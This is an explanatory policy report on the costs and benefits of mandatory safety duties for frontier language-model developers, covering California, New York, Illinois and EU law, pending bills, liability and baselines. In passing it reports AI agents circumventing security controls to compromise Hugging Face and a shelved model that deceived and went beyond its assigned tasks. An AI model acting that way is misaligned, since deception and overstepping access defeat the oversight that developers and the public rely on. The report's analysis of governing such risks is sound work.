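# Costs and benefits of mandatory precautionary safety duties for developers of large language models

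## What safety duties require, and which are already law

A precautionary safety duty is a legal obligation to assess or reduce a risk before it causes harm and while its probability is still uncertain. The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have placed such duties on developers of the most capable large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Members of the US Congress and the California legislature have proposed stricter ones. Supporters hope to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. Opponents fear compliance costs, slower innovation and a market that only the largest companies can afford to enter. Much of the disagreement depends on which duty is meant, because AI safety duties range from publishing a document to halting work.

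### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text, and often other data, to produce text. During training, the developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the training text well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that can answer questions, write code, and use software tools to run code or browse the web. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the state laws treat theft of the weights as a safety matter.

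A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a duty applies. The three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

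A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might ask a model to correct a laboratory protocol for growing a virus, test whether it breaks into a simulated company network, or spend days trying to get it to comply with requests it is meant to refuse. A developer's safety framework is its written account of which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what that action is.

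Under liability law, someone who has suffered harm sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay, though the prospect of a judgment can also make a developer more careful beforehand. A precautionary duty can be enforced even if no one has been harmed. California's attorney general, for example, can seek a penalty from a large developer that published no safety framework. The three state laws leave liability largely unchanged, since all of them preserve existing rights and remedies, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no new right for private parties to sue.

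Governments that regulate before harm occurs have to do so with little evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It recommends starting with duties that produce information. Others think the time for that has passed, and much of the argument about the newer bills is over this question.

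### A scale of stringency

Five kinds of duty, from the lightest to the heaviest, cover nearly everything that legislators have enacted or proposed:

1. Publish a safety framework. The developer writes down how it manages severe risks, makes the document public and keeps to it.
2. Assess and report risk. The developer assesses each new model, discloses the results and tells the government about serious incidents.
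3. Submit to outside audit. Someone independent of the developer checks its compliance, or tests the model directly.
4. Obtain approval before release. The developer may not release a model until a regulator agrees.
5. Limit the pace of development. The government caps the computing power that goes into research, or the speed at which capabilities may grow.

At each step the developer gives up another decision. A company that only has to publish a framework still chooses its own tests and limits. Under a licensing rule, a regulator can overrule the company, and a pace limit applies even to models it never intends to sell. Actual statutes mix the steps, though, and duties on the same step can differ greatly in how much they demand. For example, one auditor may read files for a week while another attacks a model for a month. A regulator may also have the power to pull a model from the market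 after release, which is a weaker power than prior approval but can worry a developer nearly as much.

### The enacted laws

The template is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and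 the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must produce a shorter report on each model, report incidents and make truthful statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

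"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere.

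The developer largely sets its own standard within that definition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework. This makes published promises legally binding, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The main check on this is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

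The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of weights or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes an incident in which hundreds of AI agents circumvented security controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With nobody hurt and damage far below $1 billion, a developer would have to report such an event only if it fell into the deception category. This is a gap in a precautionary law, since near misses are the least harmful source of evidence about rare disasters.

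Part of the gap came from bargaining. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late amendments that limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, removed internal risk assessments from public view and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the bill, as did labour and AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and several other trade associations wanted amendments.

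As first written, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending bill, S8828, replaced the original text with one similar to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

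The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in several ways. Before a large developer operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of oversight. This registration does not involve judging whether the model is safe. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme, and Morrison Foerster point out that it has broad power to make rules and can add reporting requirements. New York's duties can therefore grow without another vote in the legislature, whereas a California agency can only recommend new definitions. New York has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

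Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It repeats most of the California text and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Their comparison gives New York's casualty threshold as 100 people and mentions a $100 million compute-cost test, but both figures predate the amendment, and New York now uses the same definitions as the other two states. Under an engrossed version of the Illinois bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees unredacted documents, if necessary only on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes a summary and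 a redacted report within 30 days.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially met the act's requirements and must assess the developer's internal controls. These duties do not require the auditor to test any model. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework and excellent records, or fail with an ambitious framework and patchy records. The audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its framework but does little to improve the framework itself.

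Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the Illinois signing for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. The laws will probably also affect models used in other states, because a company is unlikely to build a separate version of a frontier model for each state.

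The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed commitments, including what evaluations should show. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the EU regime reaches more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. It covers large-scale manipulation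 and violations of rights, for example, which California's law does not.

The AI Act does not require third-party evaluation, but the code commits its signatories to use external evaluators, with exceptions. The Commission's powers also go beyond those of any American state. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and impose fines, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026).

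| Law | Start | Who is covered | Outside check | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Deadlines vary with severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
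| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
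| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | As in California | Annual independent compliance audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties differ more than the duties. A provider with €10 billion in turnover can be fined up to €300 million in Europe. The American maximums apply to each violation, so fines for several failures add up, but $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large. For companies of this size, the state laws probably work more through publicity and the embarrassment of being sued by an attorney general than through fines.

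### What SB 1047 would have added

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September after strong opposition from industry. According to CSIS, one of its most controversial provisions would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, including copies and modified versions, if it crossed certain risk thresholds. EU negotiators had not considered any measure that strict. SB 1047 would also have placed obligations on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, whereas SB 53 binds only developers.

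After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency and the use of third-party evaluators, and SB 53 grew out of that report. Legislators added mandatory outside review to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and New York's drafters dropped it too. CSIS concludes from this history that heavy proposals fail while modest ones that mirror industry practice become law. That was a fair reading in June 2026. It also implies that the duties that become law will have little cost or effect, because they mirror what companies already do.

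### Federal testing without a statute

Congress has enacted no general safety duty for frontier developers. The executive branch has acted without one, mostly since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, but in June it issued a voluntary framework, according to CSIS, through which companies can give the federal government access to models before deployment. By then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the government also used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and a related model, Fable.

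The voluntary arrangement has since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also describe one of the new licensing proposals as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. Such a practice can change behaviour as much as a law can, but it can end if the administration changes its mind or a new president takes office. It also gives developers little of the notice, reasons or right of appeal that a statute would normally set out.

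### Bills in Congress

Three frontier AI bills were under consideration in Washington on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues find that the bills share a design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It took the frontier-safety core of their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which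 backs private verification of AI, welcomed the bill as a route to a competitive market of independent verifiers. Trahan has since revised it. The new version combines outside evaluation with a reserve government power to block the release of models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would cover the approval step by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would cover the last step. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon after. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities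 grow. It would also combine precaution with liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The prospects of all three are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

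It is also uncertain whether federal law will preempt, or displace, state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI model development and offer a voluntary federal testing programme. Its sponsors have never formally introduced the draft as a whole. President Trump also sought to curb state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order that threatened states with the loss of federal funds. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led several states to narrow or withdraw AI legislation but did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

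### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would go well beyond SB 53. Neither is law yet. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the text of both bills, reports that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the European figure. It would also add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems, to the list of catastrophic risks. Developers would have to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, and evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large developers. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order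 a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. This power revives, in a different form, one of the most controversial ideas in SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, by Senator Josh Becker, would let the state limit the pace of AI development. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum for risk mitigation, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He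 now thinks the danger of fast self-improvement outweighs that concern, but the concern remains relevant for anyone who considers the danger smaller or more distant. Another bill introduced with them, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

According to Newsweek, the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of these California requirements if Congress passed it as drafted. A developer planning for 2028 therefore has to allow for a range of outcomes, from having to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit to having a state official with authority over its research budget.

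### The example duty

Because the laws differ so much, the calculations from here on use a single hypothetical duty. It requires eight developers to obtain an independent evaluation of each major new model before they release it. The assumed cost is $25 million a year for each developer, or $200 million a year in total.

A requirement that outsiders finish testing a model before its release is stricter than the Illinois audit, where the auditor need only check the company's compliance. It is less strict than the licence in the MONITOR Act, because no regulator has to approve the result and the developer makes the final decision.

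All of these numbers are assumptions. No statute names eight companies, and the $25 million does not come from any developer's accounts or official estimate. Both are round figures that make the arithmetic easy to follow and redo. For example, twelve developers at $10 million each would bring the total to $120 million.

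## What developers would do without the duty

The $200 million a year assumed for the example duty covers every evaluation it requires, including any that the eight developers would have bought anyway. An appraisal should leave those out, because it should count only changes from the baseline, which is what developers would do without the duty, as costs or benefits.

Large developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. An appraisal should not credit a duty with the benefits of tests like these. Suppose, for illustration, that all testing before release lowers the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 0.7%, and that the tests developers already run account for two-thirds of that fall. A duty that adds the remaining tests lowers the chance by 0.1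 percentage points, so crediting it with the full 0.3 points would overstate its benefit threefold. An appraisal would likewise overstate the duty's costs if it included the salaries of safety staff whom companies already employ.

The baseline also includes other laws and government pressure, so a new duty adds only what these would not have achieved. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have agreed to use external evaluators, with exceptions, and a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026.

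However, developers may not keep their current practices. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A duty that only requires what developers already do can still have value, because it stops them from dropping the practice later. That value depends on how likely they would be to drop it without the duty and how much harm would follow.

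### Do developers invest too little in safety?

Economists would expect developers to spend too little on safety if much of the harm falls on third parties, safety research benefits rivals, delay loses market share, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. The evidence for these conditions varies, and so do the appropriate remedies.

**Harm to third parties.** When a chatbot makes an everyday mistake, the business that uses it usually bears some of the cost, and it will pay for a model that makes fewer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this with one LLM provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates an access fee with each business. Each business can add safety training of its own before they all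 compete for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, and β sets how quickly training reduces it. If β were 0.5, for example, four times as much data would halve the extra cost.

A safer model saves the businesses money, so they will pay a higher fee for it. The provider therefore gains from safety training, even though Tsoy assumes it suffers no liability or reputational damage. But it captures only part of the saving, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for welfare in the market. Competition generally pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A legal minimum raises safety investment in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and might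 slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which the mechanism largely fails because it depends on accidents harming paying customers. Most people killed by an engineered virus would have no contract with the developer whose model helped make it, and so no way to reward developers for safety. The argument from third-party harm is therefore strong for catastrophes but much weaker for ordinary errors, which developers have commercial reasons to fix.

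**Research that benefits rivals.** A new method for controlling an unreliable AI agent may be expensive to discover but cheap to copy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers therefore do too little exploratory safety research. Trout bases this argument on economists' findings about intangible assets in general and does not measure how much AI safety research leaks to rivals. Trout also accepts that much safety work makes small improvements to established methods, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers. Even if the leakage is large, it mainly justifies public research grants or joint research. The example duty requires tests of particular models, and most of the results apply only to the model tested.

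An accident at one company can also harm its rivals. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's failure could ruin them all, so they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Their mutual insurer now requires membership. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation and suggests that AI developers could copy it. But the operators acted only after an accident, and under a federal regulator that could revoke their licences.

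**Delay and market share.** A developer that spends longer on testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Trout argues that competition crowds out work on catastrophic risks, citing reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research deserved more priority. This evidence consists of anecdotes and opinions, so it suggests neglect but does not show how much of it competition caused.

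Developers describe competitive pressure against delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Fudan University summarises a proposal for a collective pause based on the similar argument that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. This reasoning supports a common rule, because a developer loses less market share when its competitors must delay too, but such a rule does not help against competitors it does not cover.

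**Catastrophes larger than a company's assets.** Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages gives them no reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Trout asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily pay. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, and several start-ups probably could not have paid. Trout works for an AI insurer and had earlier treated this problem as the industry's main distortion, but concluded with some surprise that competition and other problems matter more.

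So large developers show little sign of being judgment-proof at $20 billion. But Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Company finances have also changed since mid-2025, and Anthropic in particular is now much larger.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates harms above the limit with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose among three levels of precaution. For each level, the table shows the chance of disaster multiplied by the total damage and, separately, by the most the developer could lose.

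| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

If the developer must pay for any disaster regardless of how careful it was, it does best with basic precautions. Including its expected loss, these cost it $60 million, compared with $75 million for advanced precautions and $205 million for comprehensive ones. Comprehensive precautions are best for society as a whole, with a total cost of $400 million compared with about $2 billion for basic ones. A duty could get the developer to take comprehensive precautions, provided the regulator knew which precautions work.

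### Liability and insurance

Without the duty, developers would still have a reason to take care, because they could be sued. Under negligence law, a company must pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable because reasonable precautions might have contained the worm.

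Courts often treat a failure to follow voluntary standards as evidence of negligence. They can also require more care than is usual in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, once a few developers adopt a cheap and effective test, the others may find it harder to defend not using it.

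Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts are reluctant to add others, so negligence is the safer assumption for a US baseline. Some states' courts may also treat AI models as products, in which case a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules would apply.

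Under negligence, a developer like the one in the table might persuade a jury that its comprehensive precautions amounted to reasonable care. It would then owe nothing and survive. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence therefore gives a company facing ruin a reason to go beyond basic precautions, while strict liability does not. This incentive weakens if juries cannot reliably tell comprehensive precautions from basic ones.

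#### Weil's case for making developers pay

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues for strict liability on the ground that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe. If so, no statute can list precautions that are sure to be enough. Having to pay for whatever harm it causes gives a developer a reason to find better precautions, which it would not have if it only had to follow a list.

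Because a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer before it had paid its victims, Weil argues that courts should award large punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophes. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still can. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would increase the sum available to victims and involve an insurer with its own reasons to be cautious.

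The main objection is that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable, but this holds only if the developer collects enough of the benefits. If a model brings $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in harm, but its developer earns only $3 billion from it, releasing the model would leave society $6 billion better off and a strictly liable developer $1 billion worse off. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a freely downloadable model that helps some attackers but helps many more defenders repair their software. Under negligence law, a court can consider such benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable overall.

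Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. In later work, Weil argues that a developer cannot be found negligent for them, since there is no precaution it failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be at fault for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take.

#### Why fear of liability may discourage testing

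When a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the record of that test can help a future plaintiff prove to a jury that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew, which may expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, as it has discouraged makers of toxic substances. This matters more in AI because outsiders rely heavily on developers to discover the dangers.

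Strict liability could encourage developers to let anyone download a model's weights, which is riskier than serving the model from their own computers. A developer that serves a model itself keeps logs that could link the model to an attack. It has no such logs for downloaded weights, so victims would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, and releasing the weights could cost the developer less in court. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury would hold that choice against it.

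Testing can also help a defendant. When the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company cited its safety tests as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this incentive to test. The evidence for an incentive to avoid testing comes mostly from other industries, so it is unclear which incentive is stronger for AI developers. The incentive to avoid testing probably matters most for dangers that a company has not yet confirmed and that outsiders do not expect it to test for.

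A testing duty complements liability by requiring the developer to look for risks, while liability gives it a reason to act on what it finds. Breaking a safety law also makes a negligence claim easier to prove, so some of a duty's effect comes through the courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability can support regulation but not replace it, because lawsuits take years and large or diffuse harms are hard to compensate. Ramakrishnan thought in 2024 that detailed safety regulation might be premature, but now calls advance regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

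Insurance adds little to the baseline at present. According to Trout, existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The insurer could inspect its members, set minimum standards and pay for shared safety research. Insurance does not guarantee any of this. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened. No such mandate is in force, so an appraisal should leave it out of the baseline and treat it as an alternative or addition to the duty.

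### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 suggest that developers will sometimes accept delay without a legal order. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The model was commercially promising. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

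The decision is a reason not to credit a testing duty with too much. OpenAI's own tests found the problem and its managers acted on it, so the example duty would have changed nothing in this case. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, though. It had launched three other GPT-6 models that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had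 prompted the delay. The delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so any commercial cost will come later.

OpenAI's earlier pause was a reaction to its agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The company stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

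Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards organisation, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Two companies chose these slowdowns under standards that they had set and could change, so the slowdowns are weak evidence of what other developers would do without a duty.

The threat of regulation may also have contributed, since both companies acted while legislators were considering much stricter rules. Trout cites research suggesting that nuclear self-regulation has lasted partly because operators feared something worse. If developers are careful because they expect a duty, their restraint could weaken once legislators drop the idea. In that case, an appraiser who treats that restraint as permanent will underestimate what the duty achieves.

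### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic evidence on voluntary commitments concerns the eight that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. Companies earned a point for each indicator that their own public documents showed they had met.

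Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Protecting weights seems to have still been difficult for a leading developer two years later, in 2026, when Anthropic decided to delay training partly for the sake of weight security.

The 47% shortfall in these scores may include promises that companies kept, because Wang and colleagues counted an action only if the company had published evidence of it, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Companies also have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, while the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 60%. The evidence ends in December 2024, before any of the American state laws.

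The scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which was much less for some companies than for others. They also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company may promise what it already planned to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to answer this question. California has since passed a law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though developers can still rewrite those frameworks.

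### How to write a baseline

Since nobody can observe what developers would have done, an appraisal should use two baselines. The low case assumes little voluntary safety work and the high case assumes a lot. An appraiser can construct them in six steps:

1. Choose the years that the appraisal covers and list the laws that will apply in them. For a duty starting in 2028, the list includes the Illinois audit. Pending bills belong in a separate scenario.
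2. Record what each developer now does about the exact thing the duty requires. For the example duty, this means finding out whether someone independent tested each major model before release. The reports that California requires are a good place to start, because large developers must describe the role of outside evaluators.
3. Identify what keeps each practice going: another law, demand from customers, fear of lawsuits, a public promise or the management's current preference.
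4. For the low case, keep the practices that law, customers or the threat of lawsuits would sustain, and assume that competition wears away the rest.
5. For the high case, assume that current practices continue and that some of the less careful developers catch up with the leaders.
6. Calculate both costs and benefits against the low case, then both against the high case, and publish the two results. Taking benefits from one case and costs from the other can make almost any duty look good or bad.

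If two of the eight developers would buy a qualifying evaluation without the example duty (the low case), the duty adds $150 million a year in costs, at an assumed $25 million per developer. If six would (the high case), it adds $50 million. It adds the full $200 million only if none would.

The benefit may fall by a smaller proportion than the cost, because the developers that would skip testing may also be the most dangerous. If the two holdouts in the high case account for half of the risk that testing could remove, the duty provides half of its full benefit at a quarter of its full cost. The appraiser therefore needs to know both how many developers would go without an independent evaluation and which ones.

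## Estimating the harm a duty prevents

A safety duty prevents harm by making bad outcomes less likely. Its yearly benefit is the fall in each harm's probability times the loss if that harm happens, summed over all the harms the duty affects:

B = Σ (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of a harm under the baseline, p₁ is its probability with the duty in force, and L is the loss in dollars. If a duty cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 3% to 2%, it would be worth $100 million a year for that harm alone. If harms on the list overlap, the appraiser will count the same disaster twice.

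### Putting a value on deaths

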